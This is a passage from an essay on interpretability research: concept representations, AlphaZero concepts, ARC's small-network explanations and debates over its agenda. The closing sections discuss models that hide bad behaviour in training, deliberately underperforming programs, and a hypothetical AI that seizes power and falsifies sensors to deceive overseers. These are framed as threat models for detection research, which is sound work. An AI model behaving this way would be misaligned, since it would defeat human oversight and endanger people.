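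Supporters of ambitious interpretability hope for exact statements like one short formula for all seven days. But the formula also covers the points on the circle between the days, so these may have meanings too. A point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for late Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since mentioning an earlier or later time moved the activations toward the previous or next day.

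Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays on the circle are meaningful. Early in Llama-3.1-8B, they moved a weekday's activations around the circle in equal steps. A step had little effect on the later layers and the output near each of the seven days, but a much larger effect between days.

The model also read sentences that named a day and one of 22 clock times. The time moved the day along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The model represented the hour, but almost entirely in directions outside the plane of the circle. When the model predicted a train's departure time, moving the day around the circle made almost no difference, while an equally large change in one of those other directions shifted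 the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, too, the days fell into seven clusters with little between them.

The model's weekday concept is therefore better described as seven separate states around a circle than as a continuous circle. It still needs two dimensions, so it remains a counterexample to the idea that every concept is a single direction. The result also shows that a formula can fit all the known points and still be wrong about the others.

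Weekdays may be a special case, because English has seven words for them and none for the points in between. Gupta and colleagues found that the steps became weaker, but did not disappear, when they excluded the model's predictions of weekday names from the measurement. Concepts with real intermediate values, such as numbers and colors, could still be continuous. A circular arrangement also doesn't prove that a network calculates with it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle to compute.

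### Chess concepts without names

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could read many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program that had never seen a human game. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also use concepts that nobody has named.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The team compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, on the assumption that some concept explained the preference. They looked for a list of weights *v*, nearly all zero, that satisfied

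*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations at step *t* of the preferred continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ for those at the same step of a worse one. The weighted total on the left then measures how strongly the concept is present. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced concepts, the team used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

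Many of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar. The team tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where the concept applied. They trained this version on examples of the concept and checked it on new ones. It learned much more from these examples than from randomly chosen positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

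Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part in the human study. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or definitions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
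|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare for pushing a pawn in front of its own king. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterward.

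Schut and colleagues tried to put the concept into words. It seems to involve using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals and prevent the opponent's plans. That description would fit much good chess, and they admit it is not clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. They also suspect that any description in ordinary language would make a new concept sound familiar, because the words already have meanings.

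The lessons sometimes failed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, describes a concept in which AlphaZero values space and active pieces over material. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson. In a new puzzle afterward, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could try to hold on to extra material.

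The study is good evidence that experts can learn something from AlphaZero's activations without a definition, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The student network experiment included a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. The grandmasters may have partly learned to look for strange moves, although the team argues that players at this level already do so. Schut also notes in her thesis that people may acquire a useful skill that differs from what the AI system represents. The weights *v* specify each concept exactly, but no one can read them, and the puzzles illustrate the concept without defining its boundaries.

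### New words for machine concepts

If a concept has no name, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers need new words because machines' concepts differ from people's. Calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron" encourages researchers to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably tracks something different.

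Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think exactness is the wrong aim for a word. A word for the precise position of the chairs around one table would be exact, but nobody would have reason to use it twice. "Thing" applies to everything and tells people almost nothing. Useful words fall in between. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but the description could be too long for people to combine easily with other ideas. "Houseboat" is easy to understand only because "house" is already a word. Their title therefore overstates their argument, which is more about convenience than about what language can express.

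Their method adds a word to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers train only the numbers for the new word. In one experiment, Google's Gemma answered each question several times and then graded its own answers. The researchers trained a new word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so that it would stand for what Gemma grades highly. Gemma graded the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the researchers asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones.

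*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can define such a word. The researchers trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. They asked Gemma a series of questions about each word, and another model condensed the replies into a description. They then replaced the word in the prompt with the description and checked whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. On average, the trained words produced 92% of the change seen in the training examples, and the descriptions produced 83%.

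This is a better test than judging whether the descriptions sound right, but it is still loose. The description of the "wrong answer" word produced 127% of the intended change. The description listed incomplete sentences, misspellings and random strings of characters, which make answers wrong but don't define "wrong". The description of a word that made Gemma use "like" more often produced only 32% of the intended change. Gemma's one-word synonyms for that word included "solitary" and "lone", perhaps because training had started from the numbers for "single".

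Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma give one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of them was "lack". The instruction "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to an English speaker, but adding it to a prompt reduced Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym. A model's definition of its own concept can thus be accurate, in the sense that it produces the right behavior, and still mislead people who read it.

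All seven words stood for things people can easily describe, so these experiments mostly tested whether a model could recover a concept its trainers already had. A later experiment came closer to a true machine concept by training a word for answers to which Gemini assigns higher probability. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the word, and 28% when it contained five examples instead. The experiment did not test whether anyone could say what the word meant.

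### Whether different learners form the same concepts

Fewer new words would be needed if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they already divided the world much as adults do. Neural networks, including AlphaZero, also contain many concepts that people recognize. Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's.

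They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who both predict two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the parts by something unobserved, called a latent variable and written Λ. For example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be the detailed states of two distant portions of gas in a container, and Λ the temperature. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, one part gives no further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
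- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Temperature approximately meets both, since a thermometer in either portion gives the same reading, and the remaining motions of the molecules are unrelated.

The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, and this includes Alice's latent because it can be worked out from either part. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each of them alone.

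The result also holds approximately, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's concept is the coin's exact chance of heads. It satisfies mediation perfectly, because anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. Alice's concept is whether the first batch came out mostly heads. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, except when the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips locate the chance of heads to within about 0.03 either way, so the answer is in doubt for about 6% of coins, with roughly 1 bit of uncertainty each. The exact average over all coins is 0.058 bits, which is the redundancy error. By the theorem, the uncertainty about Alice's concept given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy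 error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit without any information about the coin.

The translation works in only one direction here, because the exact chance of heads can't be worked out from "mostly heads". Alice's concept meets the redundancy condition but not the mediation condition. If both concepts were natural latents, each would determine the other.

"Cat" may be in the same position as "mostly heads". Either the head or the tail alone is usually enough to recognize a cat, so redundancy roughly holds. But an orange head makes an orange tail more likely even for someone who already knows the animal is a cat, so "cat" fails mediation. A network that fully accounted for the connection between heads and tails would contain the information needed to tell cats from other animals, but it might not have a separate feature for "cat". The theorem also guarantees only that some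 function translates one learner's concept into the other's, not that the function is short, so the translation could again be as long as part of a network.

The theorem also assumes that the learners agree on how to divide the world into parts, and that their latents explain all of the connection between those parts. A given pair of parts may have no natural latent. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about the parts, which is plausible for a person and a network that both recognize cats well, but least plausible for a system that predicts better than any person can. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines overtake people, and the theorem does not rule this out. Before the lessons, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles, which suggests that they and AlphaZero often disagree on the predictions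 that the theorem requires them to share.

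## Whether knowing the concepts explains the performance

Researchers who have correctly stated a network's concepts may still be unable to explain why its accuracy is 95% rather than 70%. The best evidence on this comes from networks small enough for people to inspect every weight.

### Networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC thinks researchers have put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to explain these networks first.

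ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 8, 5, the right answer is the third position. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and carry information forward in a few hidden neurons. At each step, a hidden neuron multiplies the new number by a weight, adds a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' previous activations, and replaces a negative result with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns the hidden activations into a score for each position. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution centered on zero.

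The simplest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons, 10 weights and two inputs, so the second-largest input is the smaller one. ARC hand-wrote a version of this network that is always right. Suppose it reads 3 and then 5. After the first input, its neurons hold 3 and 0. After the second, the first neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2, and the second computes 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The first neuron raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, so the scores are 2 and −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which held the 3.

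In the trained network, the weights have the same signs but their sizes don't match exactly. To see what this does, one can plot each pair of inputs as a point, with the first number *x*₀ on the horizontal axis and the second number *x*₁ on the vertical axis. Each neuron is either active or cut off at zero, and this divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first position's is

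*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. The result should be positive when *x*₀ is larger and negative when *x*₁ is larger.

In four of the wedges the network is always right, and ARC could establish this by checking which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger. The other two wedges contain the diagonal line on which the two inputs are equal. In these wedges the network is right on every input only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ are exactly equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. For example, if *a*₀ is 1.0005 and *a*₁ is 1, the difference in scores for the inputs 1.0000 and 1.0003 is 1.0005 − 1.0003 = 0.0002. Because this is positive, the network wrongly picks the second position.

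The mistakes all fall in two slivers beside the diagonal, one on each side of the origin. Each has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they cover 1/2,048 of the full 2π radians. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate should be about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. ARC measured almost the same rate when it ran the network. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to give an estimate this precise.

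In surprise accounting, ARC's method of scoring explanations in bits, this one costs about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ nearly match in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |

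Almost no surprise remains once these facts are known. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of selection, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

A one-sentence concept explanation of the same network is that it subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign. This explanation is correct, and the 100% accuracy it predicts is very close to the actual accuracy. But it omits the near match between *a*₀ and *a*₁, which takes up more than half of the 40 bits and determines how often the network fails.

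ARC's next example has 32 weights, four hidden neurons and three inputs, and is right 98.5% of the time. It has so many regions that checking every one wouldn't count as understanding the network. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of calculations, and produced two estimates of the accuracy, one needing less computation than the other. The estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the smaller one, but its analysis led to a handmade version that is right 99.99% of the time.

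### Clear concepts without an accuracy estimate

The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time. Someone who had not analyzed it would estimate its accuracy at 10%, since there are ten positions to choose from. Checking regions one by one is infeasible at this size, so ARC's researchers looked for concepts.

They found a pair of neurons that depend almost entirely on the input and on each other. One holds the largest number so far, but one step late. The other holds the amount by which the newest number exceeded that record. For the list 1, 4, 2, 6, they would hold these values:

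| Number read | Late record | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |

At each step, the first neuron computes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, which is the old record. The second subtracts that sum from the new number and replaces a negative result with zero. The two new values therefore always add up to the current record.

Three more neurons build on this pair. One computes how far the newest number is below the record. The other two make the same comparison with a record that leaves out one recent number, either the one just before the newest or the one before that. ARC calls these records leave-one-out maximums. In the list 3, 8, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 8, but leaving out the 8 gives 5. The maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and it falls to the second-largest.

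ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums with 22 hidden neurons, and this network was right 99% of the time. Supporters of ambitious interpretability want concepts like these, which are familiar, have exact formulas, and are good enough to build a working network from. But ARC could not use them to estimate the accuracy of the original network.

One reason is that the formulas cover only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that nobody has described in this way. The formulas are also approximate. ARC did not work out how large the errors are, and they matter more for the more complicated neurons. The handmade network doesn't supply the missing explanation, because it isn't a copy of the original. It makes about a fifth as many mistakes, and ARC could not match most of the original's neurons with neurons in the handmade one.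 Its success shows that leave-one-out maximums are a good way to do the task, but the original's 95.3% depends on how far it departs from that method.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling does. Sampling is hard to beat because the network takes so little compute to run. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about 3 million and give an estimate that is typically off by 0.7 percentage points. Because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

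### Attempts by others

Two readers posted partial explanations in the comments on ARC's announcement. One described the activations of four neurons with a formula that used only the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those activations. But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, and had not worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

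Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt the network's accuracy. Keane also set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network was then right every time. On such inputs, its hidden activations move along a spiral as it reads further through the list. The output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position in the list, with a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

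Someone replied to ask whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, using correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane then found that after a large input, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable pattern. Once the pattern is known, the cutoffs at zero no longer complicate the arithmetic, and the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. This is a substantial simplification, but the calculation uses only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when given those alone. Its mistakes on ordinary lists come from the other eight numbers, so an account that leaves them out cannot give the error rate.

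Another commenter reported a complete solution in mid-2026, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*. According to the commenter, the network fails only when two numbers of neighboring rank are too close together to separate, and a sum over these near-ties gives an accuracy of 0.953019, which matches the sampled figure to six decimal places. But a sample of a million inputs would typically be off by about 0.0002, so a calculation from the weights alone should differ from it by the fourth decimal place. The match suggests that both figures came from the same sample. The commenter kept the code private and did not say how much computation the method needs, which ARC's challenge depends on. Earlier in the discussion, ARC had replied that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone".

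### Addition on a clock

Concept explanations have come closer to explaining performance in networks that do modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one such network, a small transformer, uses. The network added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, but the algorithm works for any number of hours.

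On a clock with 59 hours, a network of this kind represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/59, which together give a point on a circle. The whole number *k* is a frequency, and the network uses several. At frequency 1, the points go around the circle once as *a* runs from 0 to 58, and at frequency 10 they go around ten times. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles with the identities taught in school, such as

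cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

It then scores each possible answer *c* by summing cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59) over its frequencies *k*. At the right answer, each angle is a whole number of full turns, so each cosine is 1, its maximum.

A single frequency would only weakly separate the right answer from some wrong answers. At frequency 1, an answer off by 1 still scores 0.99. At frequency 10, that answer scores only 0.48, but one off by 6 scores 0.99, because ten times 6 is 60, just past a full turn. With both frequencies together, the right answer scores 2, the answer off by 1 scores 1.48, and the one off by 6 scores 1.80. Each further frequency has near-ties at different wrong answers, so adding it makes the right answer stand out more.

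This account explains much of the accuracy. The ideal scores depend only on how far *c* is from *a* + *b*, so one calculation covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs. No single calculation covers every input to the second-largest task, because a list with two close numbers is much harder than a list without them. The remaining step is to show that the trained network stays close enough to the ideal scores. Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablation, which supports the algorithm but doesn't put a limit on the error.

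*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) then showed that some networks for the same task use a different algorithm. These networks also place numbers on circles, but they average the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, toward 8, so all three midpoints are on one line through the center. Each possible sum has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza, and the network works out the sum from the line.

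The two algorithms use the same concepts up to this point, but they differ in when they are likely to fail. The hours 5 and 11 also add up to 4, yet they are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the clock, which lies on every line. In the pizza algorithm, the score from frequency *k* is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59).

The first factor shrinks toward zero as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. A pizza network's other frequencies have to make up for the loss, and the correct answer's lead over wrong answers varies between pairs of inputs. The explanation "It puts numbers on circles and finds their sum" is true of both kinds of network, but only a more detailed explanation gives the size of that lead. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm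 it learned, and that some networks learned several in parallel.

The point halfway between *a* and *b* has half the angle of their sum, and the layer of neurons has to double that angle. In 2024, Yip and colleagues explained how it does this by showing that the neurons approximate the area under a curve. They also bounded the approximation error, so their explanation covers how accurately the layer computes as well as what it computes.

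A correct insight into networks that combine reorderings of five objects could still be useless for proving anything about them. One early explanation grouped the 120 reorderings into families, such as all those that put the third object first. Another described the networks as multiplying matrices that stand for reorderings. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these explanations into a proof, the proof guaranteed nothing, because the explanation identified real structure but didn't show in enough detail how that structure leads to the right scores.

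### How much performance is lost in a large model

Nobody can derive a large language model's accuracy from its concepts, but researchers can measure how much its performance drops when they replace its activations with those predicted from an explanation.

How large the drop in performance seems depends on how researchers report it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, which rises to 12 if researchers set the activations of one layer to zero, and to 2.24 if they substitute a sparse autoencoder's version of them. The substitute preserves 9.76 of the 10 points that the layer contributes, or 98%. But a model's loss falls slowly as developers use more computation to train it. If it takes ten times as much computation to get from 2.24 to 2.00, the altered model is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the original's computation.

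In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth as much computation. What the reconstruction leaves out may include much of what makes a leading model better than an older one.

That test is lenient, because it uses the measured strength of every feature and doesn't require anyone to know what the features mean. Paulo and Belrose tried a harder one in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). They replaced one layer of neurons in a language model with a wider layer of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and had another model write a description of each feature. They then had a language model use each description and the surrounding text to predict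 how active the feature should be, and fed these predictions back into the original model. The loss rose about as much as if they had set the layer's output to zero. The predictions therefore preserved essentially none of the layer's contribution, though the descriptions might still have helped a person guess what a feature was about.

In the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a 2024 overview of ARC's plans, one researcher wrote that sparse autoencoders recover "approximately 0% of training compute", measured by how much of a model's performance human-written explanations account for. The researcher said the same was true of principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. Another researcher agreed that the figure was negligible, but still considered it progress that sparse features are easier to interpret.

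Since then, some researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, including the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He blames weak tools and flaws in that network's design. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were in a network of the same size with an improved design, trained on the same data. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

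If he is right, one source of lost performance disappears. Neurons are the network's own parts, so there is no reconstruction error. The error in the descriptions remains. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. Their tests include simulating a neuron's activations from its description. They also sort each neuron's activity into modes, and find that some neurons have one mode and others have several. A neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would predict that neuron's activity well on most text. Whether labels like this preserve the model's performance depends on how much the model relies on the modes they omit, across thousands of neurons.

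A description can be useful well before it is precise enough for its predictions to replace a neuron's activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behavior also worked about as well as methods that need training. Detecting harmful text only requires a neuron to separate two kinds of text, while replacing its activations requires the right value on every token.

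### Stories or mathematics

ARC's own approach, by contrast, would predict a network's performance without teaching people its concepts. When a commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, ARC replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. Such an explanation would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person. ARC does not see this as a defect, since it wants explanations that computers can find and use automatically.

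Dmitry Vaintrob questioned this plan in the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The post includes a diagram in which ARC's applications all rest on a general theory of heuristic explanations, which assume no structure until someone points some out. Vaintrob thinks such a theory is about when to treat parts of a system as independent. He considers this a useful question, but sees no evidence that the answer would be a foundation for interpretability as a whole. He compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata such as the Game of Life. Drawing a diagram with cellular automata at the bottom and every physical theory above them is no evidence that the theories follow from cellular automata.

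Vaintrob expects understanding to grow through "story-centric" work, in which researchers find a suitable language for each phenomenon. His example was a network that recognizes or generates images of cats. Fur has a partly random texture, and an explanation of the network would have to specify which parts of the network to treat as independent when accounting for that texture. ARC's theory didn't suggest which ones. He also pointed out that surprise accounting is useful once researchers have an interpretation, but doesn't provide a way to find one. ARC's logic circuit example supports this point, since the score fell to 23 bits because someone had noticed how the circuit's two halves matched.

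Jacob Hilton of ARC said this was probably the best critique of ARC's research he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began. He conceded that ARC had spent too much effort listing precise properties its explanations should have. He considered independence assumptions a reasonable best guess that ARC should be ready to give up, and was more hopeful about scoring explanations in bits. He was comfortable defending the general aim of giving a mathematical account rather than a collection of stories.

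Hilton mainly argued that stories will eventually fail to explain AI systems, because an advanced system will have concepts for which people have no words. He thought current systems might already have some. The AlphaZero study gives this some support, since the team could teach grandmasters a concept from examples but struggled to say what the concept was. Hilton also argued that interpretability based on stories had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks, so its record did not justify making it the default.

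Vaintrob had suggested that networks are too intricate for one general method. Hilton answered that the same reasoning would have led people to expect gradient descent to fail, yet this simple procedure produces very complex networks. He argued that since a simple procedure builds networks step by step, a simple procedure might also build their explanations that way. He noted that this argument does not apply to brains, which no such procedure produced.

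Vaintrob rejected the test of practical usefulness because, by that standard, Darwin's theory would have counted for nothing until someone used it to breed better crops. His own test was whether researchers have learned how networks work inside and made predictions that could have failed, and he thought they clearly had. The two disagreed less about the role of mathematics than it first seemed. Vaintrob also wanted a mathematical theory, and doubted that the final account of a large network would be easy to understand. But he thought that researchers find the right mathematics by starting from particular systems. He gave the example of the physicist Lev Landau's generation, who noticed that many different materials behave alike in certain conditions before they developed a theory of why.

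ARC prefers to make as few assumptions as possible about future networks, because training might break any assumption that researchers rely on. Vaintrob answered that whether an assumption breaks depends on what it is. The assumption that a weight is exactly zero fails after the slightest change, but others survive any small change to the system, including some of the most productive assumptions in physics. If networks have regularities like that, a theory could rely on them without covering every conceivable network. He did not name one for neural networks, so this part of his case is still speculative.

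The work on AlgZoo gives some support to both Hilton and Vaintrob. Hilton's general point holds for the network with 432 weights, where good explanations involving leave-one-out maximums and spirals did not lead to an estimate of its accuracy. But ARC's mathematics has not produced a competitive estimate either, and ARC expects that a successful method would have to combine the search for features with the symmetry arguments it used on the smaller networks. ARC wants an algorithm to do most of this work. Vaintrob would presumably ask how the algorithm would select the features to look for, since people supplied them in the cases solved so far.

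## What each kind of explanation can tell people about a model's safety

A developer can test a model thousands of times and still not know how it will behave outside the tests. A model that hides its bad behavior to avoid penalties may get the same results as one that behaves well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that developers could use an explanation to tell them apart. If a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, a good explanation of its accuracy has to include that condition. Developers could then predict that the model will be less accurate outside training.

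A concept explanation might state the condition in a sentence people can read. ARC's explanations would not, and Christiano doesn't think they need to.

### An explanation of a chess program

A commenter asked ARC about explaining chess programs such as Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. Christiano replied that an estimate of how often such a program wins depends on both players, so the estimator would need an explanation of the opponent too. Gradient descent would have to find the explanation of a neural network, while people would write the explanation of a hand-coded program.

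The explanation should also answer questions that would be easy for anyone who understood the program. In a made-up example, a program wins 80% of its games but deliberately plays badly after an opening that occurs once in a million games. Someone who samples 10,000 games will probably never see this. An estimator with a good explanation could start from that opening, follow the calculation that normally leads to strong moves, and find that the program bypasses it. Its estimate of the program's chance of winning might then fall to 3%. The developer could also look for changes to the program that would raise that chance, or for other positions that violate an assumption its good play depends on.

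She would not learn that the program had stopped trying. According to Christiano, the word "trying" will never appear in the output. The number falls because the explanation has to include the mechanisms by which trying makes a win more likely.

People would not learn chess from the explanation either, because the procedure that produces it does not depend on what people find understandable. Someone who could pose a precise question whose answer was "the rules of chess" might be able to extract them, and someone who already knew the rules could use the explanation to estimate how often the program would attempt an illegal move.

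Concept research has taught people something different about the same program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that Leela's network represents the best moves of future turns, and that in certain positions its choice depends on them. A chess player can understand at once that this means the network does more than judge the current board by rules of thumb. But the finding doesn't give the probability that Leela will win from a particular position.

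### Predicting disasters without naming them

Christiano would treat attempts to seize power in the same way. Developers would use the estimator to estimate the chance that something "would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident", and this chance should rise sharply when the attempt begins. The estimator would never identify the incident as a takeover attempt.

He thinks this is enough for most purposes because developers can act on the number, either by stopping the model or by training it to make the number smaller. Winer describes the second option as ARC's goal, which is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then adjust the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Developers could do this without ever having seen the model fail. Ordinary training can penalize only what a model does in the situations developers give it, so a model can avoid the penalty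 by behaving well in those situations. A mechanistic estimate could also cover situations that developers cannot create in a laboratory.

All of this depends on Christiano's two bets, that good explanations exist and that computers can find them. It also requires very precise estimates. In a reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher at ARC said one of the objections that worried him most was that small probabilities get "lost in the noise". If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in each conversation, and the estimate of that chance is typically off by one in 10,000, the model will look the same as a safe one.

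Christiano concedes that his question about an investigation misses the case where a model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, described an extreme version to Filan in 2023. An AI system kills everyone but one person and hacks every camera and heartbeat sensor so that they keep showing healthy people. The survivor, shut in a box with access to all the sensors, could not tell that anything had happened. An estimator would correctly give a low probability that an investigation would find something wrong.

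One remedy is to ask a harder question, such as what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and held a large investigation at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants, though he calls the approach "far from bulletproof". Another reader asked whether the plan also requires a way to recognize short-term actions that lead to catastrophe much later. An investigation held too early could miss such actions.

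To close the gap completely, the question would have to be about what causes people's observations, not the observations themselves. For example, Christiano would like to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe, such as a camera that keeps showing a diamond. He has ideas about why this should work but says they are far from complete. A commenter pointed out that a mechanism labeled "diamond" might track real diamonds, pictures of diamonds, the habits of the people who labeled the training data, or some accidental correlate. ARC would then have to connect a human word to something outside the definition of the computation, which is the same problem that researchers who study concepts have.

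### Noticing an unusual mechanism

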